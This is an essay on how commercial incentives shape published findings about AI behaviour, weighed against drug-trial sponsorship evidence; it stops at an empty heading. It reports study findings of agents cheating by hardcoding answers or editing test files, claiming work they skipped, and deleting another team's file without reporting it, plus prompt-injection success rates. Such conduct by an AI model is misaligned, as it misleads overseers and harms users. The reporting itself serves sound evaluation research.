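# Commercial Incentives in Industry Research on AI Behaviour, and How to Weigh It

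## Who publishes findings about how AI models behave, and why the source matters

Developers, security companies, consultancies and research groups test artificial intelligence (AI) models and publish behavioural findings. A behavioural finding is a published claim about what a model does under stated conditions, such as how often it deceives its user, refuses a request, makes something up or breaks a rule. Companies use these findings to choose a model, governments use them to write rules, and newspapers report them. Many of the organisations that publish them also sell something to do with AI. Financial interests can shape a finding even when every number in it is true, so readers need to know something about the publisher to judge how far to believe the finding.

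On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems and sells protection for them, launched a public scoreboard called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and the one that made headlines measures "reward hacking". NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for a problem in training, where a model finds an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Gray Swan uses it more loosely, for an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) that cheats to complete an ordinary job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the two companies' models had the seven lowest rates. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest, at 62.8%. Within a week, TechRadar had covered the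 story in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), which presented it with the line "The end of reward hacking?"

Gray Swan sells to the kind of company it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises pre-release tests for developers, including scores that compare a model with its peers. Its *Latest News* includes an announcement of software that enforces rules on AI agents. The two developers at the top of Gray Swan's table, Anthropic and OpenAI, have both had close ties to the firm. An unofficial online digest titled *Gray Swan* describes the firm as an external security research partner of Anthropic, and OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, had joined OpenAI's board of directors.

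However, Faisal says Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. The results also don't closely match its commercial ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more often than Gemini 4 Neon. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different benchmark, which measures resistance to hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. On that benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against an Nvidia model 94.3% of the time, even though Nvidia is helping Gray Swan build 12 more benchmarks.

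The table is useful evidence, even though Gray Swan is not a disinterested party. A slight bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%. The order near the top is much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end is just below Neon's 8.0%. Gray Swan also has a good reason to keep its test items private, which is to keep them out of training data, but this means outsiders cannot simply rerun the test.

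### How a behavioural finding is made

A researcher picks a model, writes scenarios or prompts for it, runs them many times, scores the outputs and reports a rate. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is a simple example. The researchers wrote five scenarios in which an agent had to review a collection of code or text documents, ran 12 coding agents through them, and compared each agent's final report with the transcript of its actions. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user.

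Researchers make choices at every step. After picking a model, they still have to choose the version, how long it may reason, what software surrounds it and whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. They also choose which rival to compare it with, which can change the result. Compared with GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate is ten times as high for Gemini 4 Neon and nearly eighty times as high for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model Faisal's article leads with.

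A test scenario determines how much opportunity a model has to misbehave. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately built programming tasks in which an agent could easily cheat by writing the expected answers straight into its program or editing the files that check its work. This is a sensible way to study cheating, but the resulting rate is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in everyday programming. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, writes that when the public hears that "the model does x under conditions y", people who already worried about x tend to take the result as confirmation, while people who did not worry point to y and say that the researchers induced the behaviour.

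A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one run proves little. Gray Swan repeated each variant of its 25 scenarios five times, but the wide margins of error suggest that the lowest cheating rates, such as 0.8%, rest on few incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most capable models, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that small differences in wording can also change a result, as can the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

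A person or program must also decide which outputs count. Gabor and colleagues scored cheating in three ways: with extra tests that the agent never saw, a second language model as judge, and a detector for edits to the test files. They checked these methods against human review. The judge did very well on unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. In ambiguous cases, the score depends mostly on the researcher's definition. Faisal gives an example from Gray Swan's test, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking includes crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross. A researcher with a narrower definition might call the same act carelessness and score it as zero.

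Finally, the same runs can support very different headlines, each of them accurate. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested did not mention skipped files in about 80% of incomplete runs, or about 53% of all runs. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a test of four models across 200 coding tasks. The newest models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task tested for.

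Whether a report counts single attempts or series of attempts makes a similar difference. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attacks on the most vulnerable model succeeded 11.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.114)^15, or about 84%. A company that sells protection against such attacks will prefer the higher figure, and the model's developer will prefer the lower one.

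### The producers and what they sell

AI laboratories test the models they sell and report the results in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, behaviour and risks. A test that a developer runs on its own model is a first-party evaluation, and Faisal notes that most public safety data comes from tests of this kind. In a third-party evaluation, an outside body runs the test, though the developer may still pay that body or decide what it gets to see. Low rates of misbehaviour reassure customers, but Leicht argues that somewhat frightening results can also suit a laboratory, because a model that can scheme and plan sounds powerful.

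Security and testing start-ups sell protection and audits, which customers buy more of when models look unsafe. In March 2026 Gray Swan announced on its *Latest News* page that it had tested 13 models against more than 272,000 attacks and that "no model came out clean". This finding suits a company that sells protection, but it may also be true.

Data vendors sell the examples and human judgements that developers use in training, and some of them also publish benchmarks. Scale AI, for instance, has supplied labelled data to developers while running public leaderboards of their models. When every model fails a vendor's benchmark, the vendor can use that result to advertise data that would help a model pass.

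Some consultancies have recently begun to sell evaluations as well as advice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture among the company's outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that organisations that place evaluators inside an AI company should have no other significant commercial business with that company and should accept no payment that depends on what they find. This standard is awkward for consultancies because the large ones do business with many technology companies.

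Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have no product to promote, but they need donations and access to developers' models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, charitable foundations and staff who move between the two. He adds that the forum's rules cannot deal with the incentive to treat a developer leniently in the hope of future access. He illustrates this with an invented example about a brother and sister, which shows what the rules would allow but not that any evaluator has actually been lenient. Donors may create the opposite incentive. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluation, and it is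 easier to campaign for evaluation when tests find problems.

All of these are conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives someone a reason to prefer one result, whether or not it changes what they report, so identifying one is not an accusation. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded Gray Swan, helped draft SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and critics could say that the bill would bring evaluators business. Gray Swan replied that its business model did not depend on the bill. Hendrycks still gave up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict".

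A sponsorship effect is a difference in reported results that correlates with who funded the studies, when the studies test the same thing. Unlike a conflict of interest, which can be identified from a single study, it can be detected only by comparing many, which is how researchers came to measure it in drug trials.

### Why industry evidence cannot be set aside

Ignoring all research from interested parties would leave very little, and some of what was lost would be irreplaceable. Developers hold unreleased models, internal logs of how those models behave in use, and computing power on a scale few outsiders can afford. The Frontier Model Forum observes that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that outsiders often have trouble getting these. The forum represents developers,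 and it predictably says that outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it. But the obstacles it lists are real, and people with no reason to flatter the companies list them too.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test models in good faith. Terms of service often forbade such testing, and companies sometimes suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. The developers cited internal tests to promote the safety of their models but did not release those tests in a form that anyone could repeat. Developers are almost the only source of some evidence partly because of their own choices, so readers have reason both to consult their findings and to be wary of them.

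Access has since improved for a few. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. It said it could not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The access helps METR and, through METR's reports, the public, but it does little for a university group that wants to check a number in a system card. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found open questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science they rely on.

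### How interest can act without anyone lying

Commercial interests can shape research before it begins, through the choice of question. Ilya Kabanov carried out the study of insecure code that Lagonsin described, and Checkmarx, a company that sells application security, paid for it. Checkmarx said that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. Even if that is entirely right, the company paid to answer one question, whether AI models write insecure code, out of many about AI and programming. If security firms fund much of the research, readers will learn a great deal about flaws and less about everything else. Developers also influence the questions, even when outsiders do the testing. OpenAI has published four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

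Commercial incentives have more room to influence the choice of method, because it involves many small decisions, most of which have several defensible answers. The digest on *Gray Swan* describes how Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a benchmark of resistance to hidden instructions, where the model had the lowest rate of successful attacks. Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected mistakes in the grading, and the published numbers reflect those corrections. Researchers should correct mistakes, but a developer has a strong incentive to look for mistakes that count against its own model and little incentive to look for those in its favour, and its rivals are not there to check the grading of their own models. Even if each correction is sound, the corrections together can still push a ranking in one direction. Nothing suggests that this happened with Mythos Preview.

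Commercial incentives can last influence research once the results are in, through selective publication, which means publishing some results and withholding others depending on what they show. A laboratory might try five reasonable wordings of the same safety test, get misbehaviour rates of 2%, 4%, 5%, 7% and 12%, and publish only the 2%. That figure is accurate, but a reader who sees it alone will badly misjudge the model. Gray Swan promises to publish every result from its public tracker, which prevents selective publication there as long as the firm keeps its promise. The promise does not cover the private evaluations it sells to developers.

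Constantin reports that one principle OpenAI wants outside assessors to follow is to give the company time to fix problems before publishing them. This is ordinary good practice for security holes, since early publication would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a model misleads its users, because they go on relying on the model in the meantime, and by the time they read about the problem the company can describe it as solved.

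## How much of the evidence comes from industry, and which questions it leaves out

Developers run most of the tests that appear in their own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces the 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. The developers ran 68% of them. Others ran about 166, or slightly more than two per system card.

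The outside tests come from a small group of evaluators who appear repeatedly in different developers' cards. Developers fund some of these evaluators themselves. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it would pay Accenture to evaluate it. Funding for the outside tests comes largely from a few philanthropies, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were matched at random.

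Funders specialise in almost every field, so more concentration than random matching would produce is to be expected. Concentration still matters, because two evaluators who depend on the same donor are not fully independent of each other. The *AI safety funder bulletin* indicates the sums involved, though its figures cover AI safety work in general. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, gave nothing that year but expected to give $250 million in 2026.

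The 68% figure depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, and it gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert testing. It also covers only system cards, so it leaves out tests that outsiders run after a model's release unless a developer cites them. Because these outside tests exist, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select.

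### What developers leave out of their reports

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared later, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They checked each one for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

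Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report that did not mention the topic scored 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for bias" scored 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method scored 2, and a result with enough detail for a reader to understand it scored 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected their material. They found third-party studies by searching for each topic, and kept mainly peer-reviewed papers, so nearly every study was bound to discuss its topic in detail. They included developers' release reports regardless of which topics the reports covered. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was, so a badly designed test could earn a 3.

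Non-profit developers also scored low. In reports published at release, they averaged 0.56, the same as companies. Some of the researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that develops and hosts AI models, but the results don't favour their employer, whose own reports averaged 0.43.

The decline in reporting over time is harder to explain away. Four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental impact, while eleven released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. However, reporting on bias has been more erratic than reporting on environmental impact, and it increased again in the last quarter the study covered.

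Third parties can fill some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it produces stereotypes or works worse in some dialects. But only the developer knows where the training data came from, how many people labelled it and on what terms, and how much computing power the training took. Outsiders estimating carbon emissions may not even be able to find out where the data centre is. Only about 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and third parties added almost nothing.

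Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers about why these topics get so little attention. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company played down bias in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Sensitive content got more attention because an offensive output can embarrass a company and its customers.

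Other interviewees gave less commercial reasons. They said that good methods for measuring many social impacts don't exist, that designing them takes a lot of time, and that some organisations have nobody to do it. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is. But a lack of methods can't explain why developers stopped reporting environmental impacts they had previously reported.

### Research before and after release

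Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, and about a third of these came from the companies.

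Company research is cited more than its volume suggests. With credit for joint work shared out, the companies wrote 30% of all the generative AI papers and received 60% of the citations. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar pattern in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with industry funding became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite each other and recent work.

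Citations measure attention, and companies may get much of it because they have better data and more computing power. Still, anyone who starts with the best-known papers will find the questions that companies study more often than they would in a random sample of papers.

The companies' research concentrates on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release. Universities do far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. To find research on high-risk uses and effects, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and several other subjects. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

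Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a school of thought that focuses on unlikely but catastrophic risks. Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because universities hardly did better. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to accuracy, which includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They wrote 24 of their roughly 1,500 papers on it, while universities wrote 28 of nearly 3,600. Paying customers complain about hallucinations, so commercial interest may have pushed research towards something users care about.

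The percentages are rough. A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts. The keywords for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so they could miss a paper that used "patients" and "doctors" instead. Keywords also can't distinguish a laboratory test of persuasion from a study of people whom a chatbot has actually persuaded.

Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to sort the papers on testing by whether they studied models before release or in use. Only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with models in use, though the language models left many papers unclassified. The split was about the same for companies and universities. The sample excludes system cards and ends in March 2025. Research on AI in use is probably scarce, but the evidence that companies neglect it much more than universities do is weaker.

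### A near precedent in social media research

Social media research is a close comparison, because some of the same companies fund it and control the data it needs. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or published with their employees. They counted only ties from the previous three to five years, the period for which the journals required disclosure.

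Of the papers examined, 49% had a tie to industry, but only 20% contained any sign of one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Although 49% of papers had an industry tie, only 21% of authors did, because one such author is enough to count a paper. The tie can also be remote. A researcher who wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee four years ago might count as having a tie even in a study of Twitter. But public records also miss many ties. When the researchers compared them with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The true share of papers with ties is therefore probably above 49%, though the share affected by those ties could be far below that.

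Papers with industry ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation, much of it about users and false headlines. They were scarce in research on platform dynamics. If platform design causes harm, this pattern benefits the companies because it draws attention to what users do wrong.

Other industries have deliberately funded research that draws attention away from the harms of their products. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial distraction" and give the example of Coca-Cola, which funded extensive research on obesity and lack of exercise. Such research can be sound and still draw attention away from sugar. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, report that the tobacco industry's research council boasted of nearly 2,600 scientific papers, although most of its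 money went to subjects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. They compare this with technology companies' funding of AI ethics research, but accept that they cannot prove a similar intention.

The social media study can't prove one either. Companies may have changed what researchers chose to study, or they may have funded researchers who already had convenient interests. People who study the sharing of misinformation may also have needed the companies' data more.

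Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, has since raised the same worry about the organisations that test AI models. The comparison fits research on how AI affects people over time, because Google, Meta and Microsoft all build AI models, and only the company that runs a chatbot can see how millions of people use it.

The comparison is much weaker for behavioural findings, so the 49% figure is not an estimate for research on AI behaviour. An outside researcher cannot rebuild Facebook's feed, but can send thousands of prompts to a commercial model and publish results that contradict the developer. AI companies also publish a good deal about faults in their own models, including cheating and deception. Much of their evidence appears in system cards or on company websites, where the tie to the company is obvious.

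### How funding can tilt a field of honest researchers

In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use a formal model and the history of medicine to argue that industry funding can bias a whole field without corrupting any individual in it. For this to happen, researchers must use different methods and the field must reward people on merit.

Suppose 100 researchers study whether chatbots harm heavy users. Fifty run experiments in which people give up their chatbot for two weeks, and 20% of their papers report harm. The other fifty follow users for a year, and 60% of their papers do. All 100 are honest and believe in their own method. If each publishes one paper a year, 40% of all the papers report harm.

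A chatbot company now gives grants to 20 of the researchers who run short experiments. It chooses them because it likes their past results, and it asks for nothing in return. The money lets each of them publish three papers a year. Short experiments now account for 90 of the 140 papers, or 64%, and the share of papers reporting harm falls to 34%.

Universities then hire the next generation of researchers partly on the basis of publications. Suppose the new researchers use the two methods in the same proportions as the published papers, so that 64 out of 100 run short experiments. If the company again funds 20 of those 64, the 64 together produce 104 of the 140 papers, or 74%. After one more generation, short experiments account for 81% of papers and only 27% of papers report harm, even though no researcher has changed a method or hidden a result.

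The tilt grows only if both conditions hold. If everyone used the same method, the company could not prefer some researchers over others for their method. If publications did not help people get jobs, short experiments would stay at 64% of the papers.

Checking each researcher's integrity would not reveal the problem, because all of them are acting honestly. Holman and Bruner also consider independent funding, which may not correct the bias. In the example, a public funder that rewarded long publication records would give much of its money to the researchers the company had already helped.

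The method the company favours is not necessarily the worse one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue in their 2025 article that experiments with short breaks from social media can miss harms that build up over years, but year-long studies have their own problems, such as separating a chatbot's effect from everything else that happened to its users. If the short experiments were more accurate, the company's money would improve the literature. But the company chose the method for the results it gives, so the method's success is weak evidence of its accuracy.

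The model shows that this can happen, but not that it has happened in research on AI. Counts of topics and citations cannot show that it has. Someone would have to compare the methods that funded and unfunded researchers were using before the grants began.

### Access and skill as an explanation

Companies may simply study what they have the access and skill to study. Most alignment research requires control over how a model is trained, which few universities have. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are very critical of industry but accept that companies are often uniquely placed to detect the harms their products cause.

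Researchers inside laboratories also raised some important questions early. Strauss and colleagues cite an article on faulty reward functions, the cause of what people now call reward hacking, that OpenAI published in December 2016, almost ten years before Gray Swan's scoreboard made headlines. They also credit Anthropic with research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and OpenAI with early evaluations of models in use. Without company research, the public would probably have learned about these problems later.

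This explains the amount of company research on alignment well, but it poorly explains the shortage of research on AI in use, because companies already hold the records of real conversations. Anthropic has built a tool, Clio, for studying patterns in conversations while protecting privacy, although Strauss and colleagues point out that it left out business customers who connect their own software to the model.

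Companies have some good reasons to be careful with such records, such as protecting users' privacy, and others that mainly protect the company, such as avoiding lawsuits, so access alone can't explain what they publish. They may also have done research they didn't publish, which wouldn't be included in a count of published papers.

### Checking which questions have answers

Before weighing any single finding, a reader can check what the whole body of work covers. The method is to list what a buyer, a user and a regulator would each want to know, and then to mark which questions the published research answers and who answered them. For a general-purpose chatbot, the evidence described so far gives a list like this:

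| Question | Who would ask | Published answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model cheat or misreport its work on set tasks? | Buyer | Several, from developers and outsiders |
| Do safeguards hold up in products that other companies build on the model? | Buyer, regulator | Little or nothing, according to Strauss and colleagues |
| Does it work worse for some groups of people? | User, regulator | Some, with the most detail from outsiders |
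| Can people become addicted or attached to it? | User, regulator | None in Strauss and colleagues' sample, which ends in March 2025 |
| How much energy does it take to train and run? | Buyer, regulator | Few, and the developer holds the data |
| Who labelled the training data, and under what conditions? | Regulator | Few: about 15 of 186 release reports mention this labour |

It is best to write the list of questions before reading the research, because readers otherwise tend to take their questions from the published studies. If the research leaves out a question because nobody knows how to measure the answer, the gap is little evidence of anyone's motives. But it is reasonable to ask why developers have stopped publishing answers they used to provide, as with environmental impact.

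Good results on some questions can't answer the ones that haven't been studied, though a lack of studies isn't evidence of harm. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients might find twenty reassuring studies of how the model behaves on set tasks and still not know what happens to patients who rely on it for six months.

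## How far sponsorship shifts results: the record in drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of a sponsorship effect. Companies and independent researchers run trials of similar drugs, most published trials list their funders, and researchers have spent decades comparing the two groups' results.

In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues pooled these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical evidence. They drew on 75 papers, which covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every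 100 industry-funded studies would. Industry-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

The effect is moderate and easy to overstate. *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, the National Academies' record of a 2023 workshop, describes industry studies as "about 30 times more likely" to report significant benefits, apparently an error for about 30% more likely.

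Industry studies do at least as well as others on the usual checks of research methods. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference in how well researchers assigned patients at random or followed them up. Industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. By the end of 2002, 13 studies had compared the methods of industry research with those of other research, and none had found industry's to be worse. Sound methods are therefore weak evidence that a sponsor had no influence.

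There may also be an innocent explanation, which is that companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. The pooled figures can't rule this out, because they don't compare the same drugs under different sponsors. The effect also doesn't always favour industry. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the opposite in animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol.

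### The same two drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, got round this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then funded a series of trials against Prozac, Eli Lilly's best-selling rival. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

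Both groups of trials compared Effexor with Prozac, so the difference in their results can't be due to companies testing better drugs. If Effexor is better than Prozac, it should tend to win no matter who pays for the trial. The same is true if Wyeth picked Prozac because it was easy to beat.

Oostrom found that the objection is partly true of drug trials in general. Companies do fund trials of more effective drugs, and they also choose weaker drugs to compare them with. A simple comparison of industry trials with other trials doesn't separate these two choices from the sponsorship effect.

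The Effexor example is weak evidence by itself because it covers only three trials. Effexor won 13 of the 17 trials overall, and three picked at random would have about a 12% chance of including no more than one win. Oostrom therefore collected 509 published, randomised, blinded trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with a total of 1,215 arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment).

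Paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, illustrates the calculation. In trials where paroxetine had a sponsor, 47% of patients taking it responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. Paroxetine's lead was therefore 14 points larger when it had a sponsor. Oostrom made the same comparison for 42 combinations of drugs, and in 31 of them the drug had a bigger advantage when it had a sponsor.

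Across the whole collection, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's reported advantage, where a standard deviation measures how widely results vary between arms. That is about half the average arm's advantage of 0.35 standard deviations over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come first in its trial, while the average arm came first 39% of the time.

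The estimate of 0.17 has a range of uncertainty from about 0.07 to 0.27, and it changes with the method of analysis and the drugs included. Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life. A drug reaches the market partly because its early trials went well, and some of that success may be luck that later trials don't repeat. When Oostrom allowed for a drug's age, the effect fell to 0.14. It fell to 0.10 when larger trials counted for more. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

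The effect was larger, at 0.25, among combinations of drugs that only companies had tested. This makes sense if money is the cause, because when Wyeth pays for one trial and Eli Lilly for another, the sponsors want opposite results, whereas a university has no reason to prefer either drug.

### Trials that nobody publishes

Oostrom looked for the cause both in how companies ran their trials and in which results were published. Trials of the same drugs had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients whether or not a sponsor was involved, and adjusting for these and other features left the effect at 0.16. Publication made much more difference. An extra standard deviation of advantage raised the chance of publication by 15 percentage points for a sponsored drug and by 3 points for a drug without a sponsor, though the 3-point rise could easily be noise.

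Selective publication can create a sponsorship effect even when every trial is faultless. Suppose a company's drug is exactly as good as its rival, and the company runs ten trials. Chance alone will put the drug ahead in about five of them. If the company publishes those five and withholds the rest, its drug will come out ahead in every published trial. A university that ran the same ten trials and published them all would report that the drugs performed about equally. A reader who checks the methods of the company's published trials will find nothing wrong.

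It is hard to say how much of the sponsorship effect is due to trials going unpublished, because most of those trials' results are still unavailable. Oostrom found results for 77 unpublished trials, and adding them cut the effect by 20%. But there must be many more, since only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in Oostrom's collection.

Oostrom therefore assumed that about three trials were missing for each one in the collection, and that the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones found. On those assumptions, selective publication explains about 90% of the effect. If only the unpublished trials represent others like them, it explains about 50%.

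Oostrom concludes that selective publication accounts for most of the sponsorship effect. That is plausible, but the two larger figures rest on guesses about trials that perhaps nobody outside the companies has seen, and both have wide margins of error. The evidence that trial design matters little is also imprecise. Oostrom's best estimate is that the trials' recorded features explain 4% of the effect, but the data are consistent with anything up to 45%. Unrecorded features, such as how closely staff monitored patients, could add to that share.

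### Checking journals against the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report the results of all its main trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA also receives the plans before the trials begin, so the company can't hide a trial or quietly change what it set out to measure. Researchers can therefore use the FDA's files to see what is missing from the published record. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by a group led by Erick Turner, compared the files on 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals.

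The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and all but one of these were published in journals. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, and another 11 were published in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made the result look positive. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) were apparently successful, whereas the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

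The antidepressants' average benefit was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files, so doctors who trusted the journals overestimated how much the drugs helped. Psychiatric News reported that each drug still worked better than a placebo once the researchers had counted the unpublished trials.

Turner's group couldn't tell whether the companies had held results back or the journals had rejected them. Oostrom's findings suggest the companies held them back, because a journal that only preferred strong results would do so whether or not the winning drug had a sponsor. There is some evidence that doctors give less weight to company-funded trials, but doing this doesn't let them learn what happened in unpublished ones.

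In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The table covers both sets of trials.

| Trials | FDA's judgement | Total | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 older drugs | Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
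| 12 older drugs | Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| 4 newer drugs | Positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| 4 newer drugs | Negative | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Reporting was better for the newer drugs. By Turner and colleagues' count, which differs by one trial from the original, the share of negative trials that journals reported as negative rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. The average benefit for the older drugs was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. For the newer drugs it was 0.29 and 0.24, so the exaggeration had halved. These figures are also in standard deviations, but these measure the spread between patients, so the figures aren't comparable with Oostrom's.

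The remaining problems involved two of the four drugs. The makers of vilazodone ran seven trials, five of which failed, and only the two successful ones appeared in journals. Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine appeared together in a single article that combined their results. The article also changed the planned method of accounting for patients who had dropped out, and the combined result became statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the result was not significant. The article did report each trial's results separately, but only from the fifth page of its results section onwards.

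Selective publication also affected the evidence on drugs for other conditions. At the National Academies workshop, Lisa Bero, a researcher who studies bias in medical evidence, described 19 industry trials of gabapentin for nerve pain. Seven were never published, and some of the others were published with the planned main measure replaced by one that gave a significant result.

### How each company's drug can beat the others

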